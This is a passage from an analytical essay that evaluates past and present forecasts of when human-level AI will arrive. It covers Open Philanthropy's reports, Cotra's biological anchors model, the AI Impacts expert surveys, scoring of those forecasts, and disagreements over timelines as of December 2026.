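He had long objected to the argument that a risk deserves money because nobody can prove its probability is tiny. For comparison, he gave at most a 5% chance to meat grown from stem cells competing with ordinary meat within 20 years, and the same to a pill that worked extremely well against many cancers. He argued that AI was different because his investigation could have led him to a lower probability and had not.

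Karnofsky's use of the word "robust" calls for more caution. He meant partly that it would take at least 6 to 12 months of further work to bring his estimate below 10%. That is a prediction about his own opinion, which could be wrong even if it stayed stable. The conversations behind the estimate were mostly undocumented, and he said he did not expect the post to convince outsiders. The estimate was a reasonable basis for a funder's decision, but other people had little reason to adopt it.

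### Old forecasts and new ones

Karnofsky's post also said that Open Philanthropy was studying how well past long-term predictions about technology had turned out. In October 2019, Muehlhauser reported in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that it was hard to learn much from forecasts made at least ten years ahead. He gave seven reasons:

- Many forecasts were too vague to judge.
- The facts needed to check a precise forecast were sometimes unavailable.
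- Forecasters rarely gave numerical probabilities.
- There was usually no simple method to compare them with, so nobody knew how hard the questions had been.
- Forecasters had weak or unclear incentives to be accurate.
- Few studies could show what had made some forecasts better than others.
- Old forecasting exercises might not resemble the forecasts a funder makes.

A 1964 prediction that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988 did not specify how accurate the forecasts had to be. A 1967 forecast of the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000 was precise, but the two sources available for checking it disagreed, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

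Muehlhauser had commissioned a new study from the team whose work he cited in the review. The study, Mullins (2018), focused on long-range forecasts and had a preregistered plan, but several of the same problems made its results hard to interpret.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock had avoided most of these problems by asking experts for probabilities about politics and economics up to 25 years ahead. When he published the main results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due. In 2023, Tetlock and colleagues reported that on longer forecasts, specialists had done better than generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not changes to national borders. Expertise can therefore help with some long-range questions, but the results don't show whether AI timelines are among them.

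In 2019, Open Philanthropy also commissioned 111 forecasting questions about AI progress from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions. The questions had horizons from six months to more than six years. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) scored the forecasts for the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. About 70% of these forecasts did better than treating every value in the allowed range as equally likely, but the average score was much worse than Metaculus's average for questions of this type.

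If such forecasts are calibrated, the true value should fall in each tenth of the predicted distribution about a tenth of the time. Taken together, the Metaculus forecasts passed this test, but only because opposite errors roughly cancelled out. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI ability, and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers.

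Prieto's analysis tested calibration, which was not possible with the predictions in Muehlhauser's companion study. It showed that a good overall result can hide opposite errors on the questions that matter. Prieto found no strong evidence that forecasts about two years ahead were worse than those under a year, but two years is much shorter than the decades a long-range forecast covers.

### Back to the brain

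In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, returned to the comparison between computers and brains that Muehlhauser had given "very little weight". Cotra's "biological anchors" report estimated when somebody could afford to *train* a transformative model, whereas the older projections estimated when somebody could afford to run a machine as powerful as a brain. Training a model means adjusting it repeatedly on data, which usually takes far more computation than running it once.

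The model looks for the first year in which this condition holds:

computation needed with 2020 methods ÷ improvement in algorithms since 2020 ≤ dollars spent on training × computation per dollar

Cotra estimated the first quantity in six ways. A commenter in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, an online discussion from December 2025, quotes the median estimates and the assumed rates at which better algorithms would reduce them.

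| Starting point | Operations needed with 2020 methods | Time for the requirement to halve |
|---|---|---|
| A brain's computation while a person grows up | 10²⁸ | 3.5 years |
| Brain-like network, quick feedback | 10³¹ | 3 years |
| Network with a size based on the human genome | 3 × 10³³ | 3 years |
| Brain-like network, slower feedback | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 years |
| Brain-like network, very slow feedback | 10³⁸ | 2 years |
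| All the computation in the evolution of brains | 10⁴¹ | 2 years |

"Feedback" here refers to how long the model must work on a task before it gets a signal of whether it did well. The estimates span thirteen orders of magnitude, an even wider range than the brain estimates in Grace's 2015 calculation. Cotra combined them into one distribution. According to Alexander (2022), in *Biological Anchors*, this distribution gave transformative AI a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

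Cotra answered some of Muehlhauser's objections. He had seen no clear way to project improvements in algorithms, but Cotra at least had data, mainly from a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown. They found that matching the performance of AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, took about 44 times less computation by 2019. Cotra also included the computation needed for training, which partly answered the objection that software would be the bottleneck, because developers produce capable software through training. That answer holds only if existing methods would succeed with enough computation.

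The brain comparison remained weak. One defender in the 2025 discussion called the approach the worst way to predict timelines "except all those other approaches that have been tried". The defender worried most about the assumption that human technology lags behind nature by about the same amount in different fields. The written support for that assumption was an eight-page document.

In August 2022, *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040* (Stein-Perlman, 2022) reported that Cotra had moved the forecast's median from 2050 to 2040. The expected wait had fallen from 30 years to 18 in two years, whereas Muehlhauser had suspected that the predicted date in older forecasts kept moving later.

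Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, judged that many of Cotra's assumptions had held up but that a date in the 2050s "no longer seems plausible". According to Alexander's diagnosis, quoted in a comment under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, Cotra came close on spending and the price of computation but expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, when the true figure was about 200%. Over five years, algorithms would become about 4 times as efficient at the first rate and about 240 times as efficient at the second.

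Cotra had relied mostly on the AlexNet data, which track progress at one task, and later research showed that measured progress varies about tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Cotra also assumed slower progress than the AlexNet data imply, which is that the compute needed to match AlexNet halves every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 68% a year.

*Contra Alexander's half defence of Bio Anchors* instead attributes the error to the estimate of how much computation transformative AI needs. It is hard to tell from a wrong date alone whether the forecast overestimated this requirement or underestimated algorithmic progress, because a tenfold overestimate of the requirement delays the forecast exactly as much as missing a tenfold gain in algorithms. Researchers can measure algorithms now, but they cannot check the requirement until transformative AI exists. The assumptions that held up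 best, those about price and spending, did not involve the brain, so Muehlhauser's scepticism about comparing AI with the brain still looks right.

It is also too early to call the 2050 date wrong by Cotra's own definition, which required AI able to make the world economy grow ten times faster, or about 20% to 30% a year. Matthew Barnett still thought a median of about 2050 was reasonable for AI that capable, and gave 2045 as his own, in a reply to Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025).

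Cotra took the idea of transformative AI from Karnofsky's 2016 post, so her report has a documented link to Open Philanthropy's earlier work. The report came after Muehlhauser's review, but that does not show that the review prompted it.

### Explicit numbers and old intuitions

Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy took a different approach to limited evidence. Davidson treated each year of AI research since 1956, or each increase in effort, as a trial that might produce human-level AI. The forecaster chooses the chance of success on the first trial and lowers it after each failure. The result depends heavily on that initial choice. In a simple version with one trial a year and no success by 2020, a first-year chance of 1 in 2 gives about a 20% chance of success by 2036, while 1 in 100 gives 9% and 1 in 1,000 gives 1.5%.

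Still, critics could now dispute specific numbers, which Muehlhauser had found almost impossible in 2015. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, recalled that he replaced the values in Cotra's spreadsheet with ones he thought more accurate and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky objected that if the same model could give 2030 or 2050, people were probably starting from an intuition and looking for values to fit it.

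Muehlhauser had suspected the same of his own reasons. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that they still played a central part. If Kokotajlo remembers correctly, an explicit model can change someone's forecast date, which Muehlhauser's conversations rarely did.

Karnofsky brought these reports together in a 2021 blog post. He gave transformative AI a chance of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He also cited the companion study on past hype, which he had first used five years earlier. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, an outside critique, noted that six of the nine analyses in his summary table came from Open Philanthropy. Outside experts had reviewed Open Philanthropy's technical reports, but agreement among the nine analyses was weaker evidence than it would have been if they had come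 from nine independent groups.

### Did long timelines steer the money?

On 20 December 2025, Yudkowsky accused Open Philanthropy and people close to it of having held badly mistaken views on AI timelines, publicising them and using them to decide funding. His main example was Cotra's 30-year median. He recalled staff telling him that MIRI should expect funding decisions to follow roughly that view. He asked for evidence that people with shorter timelines had controlled substantial funding before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

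One commenter in the LessWrong discussion, who had worked at a research centre that Open Philanthropy funded, agreed that "~30 year median timelines" was a fair summary of Open Philanthropy's position around 2020. But the commenter thought this had made little difference to technical grants, because funders usually concentrate on the cases where AI arrives soon and their help matters most. Open Philanthropy staff had also refused to tell the centre their views on one question, to keep grantees from copying them.

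Karnofsky replied that a 10% to 50% chance by 2036 had been "plenty to motivate urgent action". While overseeing the AI work from 2016 to 2022, he spent much time on what to do if only ten, five or three years remained. He now put the chance by 2036 above 50% and accepted that his earlier timelines might count as bad. But he thought following the people with the shortest timelines would often have led to worse decisions, since many of them wanted less spending on policy.

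Others disputed how uniform the views had been. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, reported a 2017 exercise in which eight people at the university's Future of Humanity Institute drew probability curves for human-level AI. Their medians ranged from 2024 to 2079, with a middle value of 2034. This is good evidence against the charge as it applied to Oxford, because Ord had the original curves, but it doesn't cover the people who controlled Open Philanthropy's money. Another commenter remembered a private 2018 talk at which people close to Open Philanthropy took short timelines seriously but asked for secrecy, partly because they feared attracting others to AI. If that is accurate, Open Philanthropy's public reports may have been misleading about its advisers' beliefs.

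Yudkowsky did not think that conceding a 10% chance by 2036 answered his criticism. He compared it to a respectable passenger on a sinking ship saying there was a 10% chance it would go down within a week. The comparison assumes that people would have acted sooner if Open Philanthropy had stayed silent, and his critics denied that they would have.

Karnofsky's 2016 post is the strongest evidence on funding because he wrote it before anyone had a reputation to defend in this dispute. It shows that the possibility of AI within 20 years raised the priority of the whole cause, but not how timelines affected individual grants. Most of the later testimony on that point, from both sides, relies on memory. However, a commenter cited Open Philanthropy's own account of one grant to MIRI, for which it had considered between $500,000 and $1.5 million. It chose $500,000, according to the commenter because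 of the signal a larger grant would send, not because of a forecast of when AI would arrive.

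## How the review's claims look in December 2026

### No HLMI by October 2025

Muehlhauser confidently predicted that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would not arrive within 10 years. That period ended in October 2025, and he was right. No machine came close to passing his test, which required it to match the median worker in 95% of the occupations that the US government lists, including electricians, surgeons and many others who work with their hands.

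AI also fell far short at work done on a computer, which researchers could by then measure directly. In *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real paid freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported rates of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

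Nobody had a measure like this in 2015, but it differs from the HLMI test. It covers only remote work and counts projects rather than occupations. An agent could complete 41% of the projects in every line of freelance work without being good enough to replace the median worker in any of them. But a second freelancer wouldn't score 100% either, because some people's work would be worse than the original, so 41.3% may be closer to a typical professional's score than it looks. The HLMI test also allows six months of training and 10,000 times the worker's cost, and an agent with those resources might do better.

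Muehlhauser deserves only a little credit for the correct prediction, because most experts would have made it too. The median respondent in the TOP100 survey put the chance of HLMI by 2024 at 10%.

The result is also very weak evidence for or against his interval of 10 to 120 years. Only the lower end has passed so far, so the result fits intervals of 10 to 20 years or 100 to 1,000 years equally well. Suppose one forecaster had given HLMI a 15% chance of arriving in the first decade and another had given it 1%. The first gave an 85% chance that it would not arrive in that time and the second gave 99%, so the result favours the second forecaster by a factor of only about 1.2.

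Even if HLMI arrived in, say, 2040, that would be only one hit. If one forecaster's 70% intervals contain the true value 70% of the time and another's only 50% of the time, a hit is 1.4 times as likely from the first as from the second. Telling such forecasters apart takes dozens of intervals on separate questions.

### Atari, PlayStation and Grand Theft Auto

The review's video game forecasts are harder to score, partly because Muehlhauser offered them as an example of how somebody might reason, not as his own. His imaginary forecaster began with the fact that no general system of 2015 could beat the whole Atari 2600 library. In *Agent57* (2020), DeepMind researchers reported a program that beat a standard human score on all 57 games in the usual test set, but the full library has several hundred. Levermore (2023) checked a list of AI milestones in February 2023 and judged that AI had met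 neither the milestone for beating professionals at all Atari games nor the one for playing any random computer game. In 2016, AI researchers had given each milestone an even chance of being met within 10 years.

The forecast that human-level play across the PlayStation 3 library would take at least 15 years can't be confirmed until October 2030, though it could be proven wrong sooner. The last example, beating Grand Theft Auto V using only the pixels on the screen, had no date and was instead the point at which the forecaster would start paying attention.

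Levermore found that by 2023 AI had advanced faster than researchers expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics. Someone relying on a games result as a warning could therefore have missed the progress in office work.

### The survey he asked for

AI Impacts ran the kind of repeat survey Muehlhauser had asked for, on a much larger scale, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It invited everyone it could contact who had recently published at leading AI venues (two conferences at first, six venues from 2023). These surveys avoid all three of Muehlhauser's objections to the older ones, because the respondents are AI scientists, are not mainly enthusiasts for human-level AI, and were invited under an objective rule.

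*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the results of the 2022 and 2023 surveys and compares them with those from 2016. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 10% chance, all tasks | 50% chance, all tasks | 50% chance, all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2025 | 2061 | 2136 |
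| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

The response rates are lower than the TOP100 survey's 29%, but people had less opportunity to decline out of dislike for the topic. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. The known gaps in who responded also don't all bias the results toward early dates. People who had taken their first degree in Asia were less likely than average to respond, and those who did expected human-level AI sooner.

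The survey also uses the name HLMI, but for a harder target than Muehlhauser's. It requires unaided machines to do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers", whereas machines that did ordinary work in most occupations would meet his definition, even at a far higher cost. The change from the TOP100 group's 2050 to the 2061 date given in 2016 therefore does not show that researchers had become more pessimistic. The two definitions are easy to confuse, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, wrongly attributes Müller and Bostrom's wording to the 2023 survey.

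A random part of the sample instead estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. In 2023, their even-odds date was 69 years later than the date for tasks. This makes little sense, because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that were better at every task should be able to do every job.

Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that nothing would badly disrupt science. Before answering, the occupation group also had to forecast when four jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, would be automated, and then name a job that would be among the last. This second difference seems the more likely cause, because it made people think about hard cases first. Karnofsky had suspected the TOP100 respondents of answering without much thought. Grace and colleagues' respondents gave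 much later dates when they had to break the question into parts, though that doesn't make those dates more accurate.

A smaller change in wording also affected the forecasts. In 2023, people asked for the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of arriving put it 17 years away, while those asked for the probability of HLMI by fixed years put the same point 34 years away.

### Does the date keep slipping?

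The AI Impacts surveys are a better test of the slippage Muehlhauser saw in older forecasts than the chart he used, because similar groups of people answered nearly identical questions. If the forecast date for all tasks had slipped by a year every year after 2016, it would have been 2067 in the 2022 survey and 2068 in the 2023 survey. The actual dates were 2060 and 2047. The forecast date for all occupations moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier in about a year.

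The large shift in 2023 came after the launch of ChatGPT. Grace and colleagues found that people from the four added venues held similar opinions to those from the original two, so the wider pool of respondents does not explain the shift.

Muehlhauser suspected that forecasters fall back on answers of 10 to 50 years. Researchers' answers about tasks stay within that range, at 45, 38 and then 24 years, but their answers about occupations are 120, 142 and 93 years. So if researchers have this habit, asking about occupations instead of tasks is enough to break it.

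Even if forecasts had slipped steadily, that would have been weak evidence of bias. On the lognormal curve used earlier to illustrate Muehlhauser's interval, the median date for HLMI as of 2015 is about 2050. Someone who held that view and learned nothing over the next ten years except that HLMI had not arrived should have moved the median to about 2059, a slip of nearly a year per year without any bias.

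### Right about the pace, wrong about mathematics

The 2016 survey also asked about 32 narrower tasks, such as transcribing speech and folding laundry, which let researchers score its forecasts. Levermore judged that AI had achieved 10 of the tasks by February 2023, while the median forecasts implied about 9. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21. This is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Multiplying the forecast time until each task was achieved by 1.5 gave a worse score of 0.27, and dividing it by 1.5 gave 0.29.

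Levermore concluded that the experts had been fairly accurate. They were accurate about the overall pace, but their distinctions between tasks added almost nothing. Their forecasts implied nine successes out of 32 tasks, or 28%, and giving every task a 28% chance would have scored about 0.22, almost as good as the experts' score. Levermore's method may have hidden some of their skill, because it rounded most probabilities down, and some of the judgements about which tasks AI had achieved were subjective.

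The researchers' forecasts for mathematics did much worse. In 2016 they gave AI an even chance of producing and proving top theorems by 2066. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the over 1,000 researchers who answered the December 2024 survey gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem of the Millennium Prize kind. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that OpenAI had published a computer-checked solution to a Millennium Prize problem, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, about 28 years before that date. By October, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

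Muehlhauser expected this sort of unevenness. Two months after the Millennium Prize result, the best score on the Remote Labor Index was still below 50%.

### 2027, 2030 or 2050

Forecasters still disagree by decades, though most now leave physical work out of the milestones they forecast. A commenter on the essay *Broad timelines* expected people to argue for years about whether AI had passed any such milestone. The Forecasting Research Institute avoided this problem in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) by asking its panel when most panelists would agree that the milestone had been reached.

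The milestone is a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. It requires much better and cheaper work than Muehlhauser's HLMI does, but it doesn't require robots. The median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have excellent forecasting records.

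Both dates assume that the milestone arrives before 2100, and each group's median estimate of that chance was 80%. Without that assumption, the dates are later. The experts gave a 75% chance by 2065 if the milestone arrives this century, so a straight line between their two dates puts the year for a 50% chance overall in the late 2050s. This estimate is approximate because it combines medians from separate answers.

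Others expect similar abilities much sooner. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicted that AI would match the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean roughly the point when a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the best human team without AI.

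Some of this disagreement comes from differences in timing and definitions. The institute's panel answered in April and May, before the mathematics results that Patel gave as a major reason for the change of mind. AI could also be superhuman at AI research in 2027 and still be years from beating most lawyers and accountants. Even if all these dates referred to HLMI, they would fall within Muehlhauser's interval of 10 to 120 years, which shows how little it ruled out.

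The 2027 forecast changed in response to evidence, unlike most of the forecasts that Muehlhauser discussed in 2015. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, had given the same milestone a 50% chance of being reached before 2029. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, then estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues revised their forecast because of that estimate, so a critic who thinks METR is wrong can challenge the revision on that ground.

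Recent scores give some support to people who forecast early dates. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected that by the end of 2026 AI could complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80% reliability. A model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports an earlier round, in which the median expert expected the best score on a hard programming test to reach 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the test's problems soon after that round ended.

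But forecasters can be right about benchmarks and still be wrong about HLMI. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecasts from an open survey were about right on benchmarks for 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. People can agree on next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about how soon such scores will lead to machines that do most jobs.
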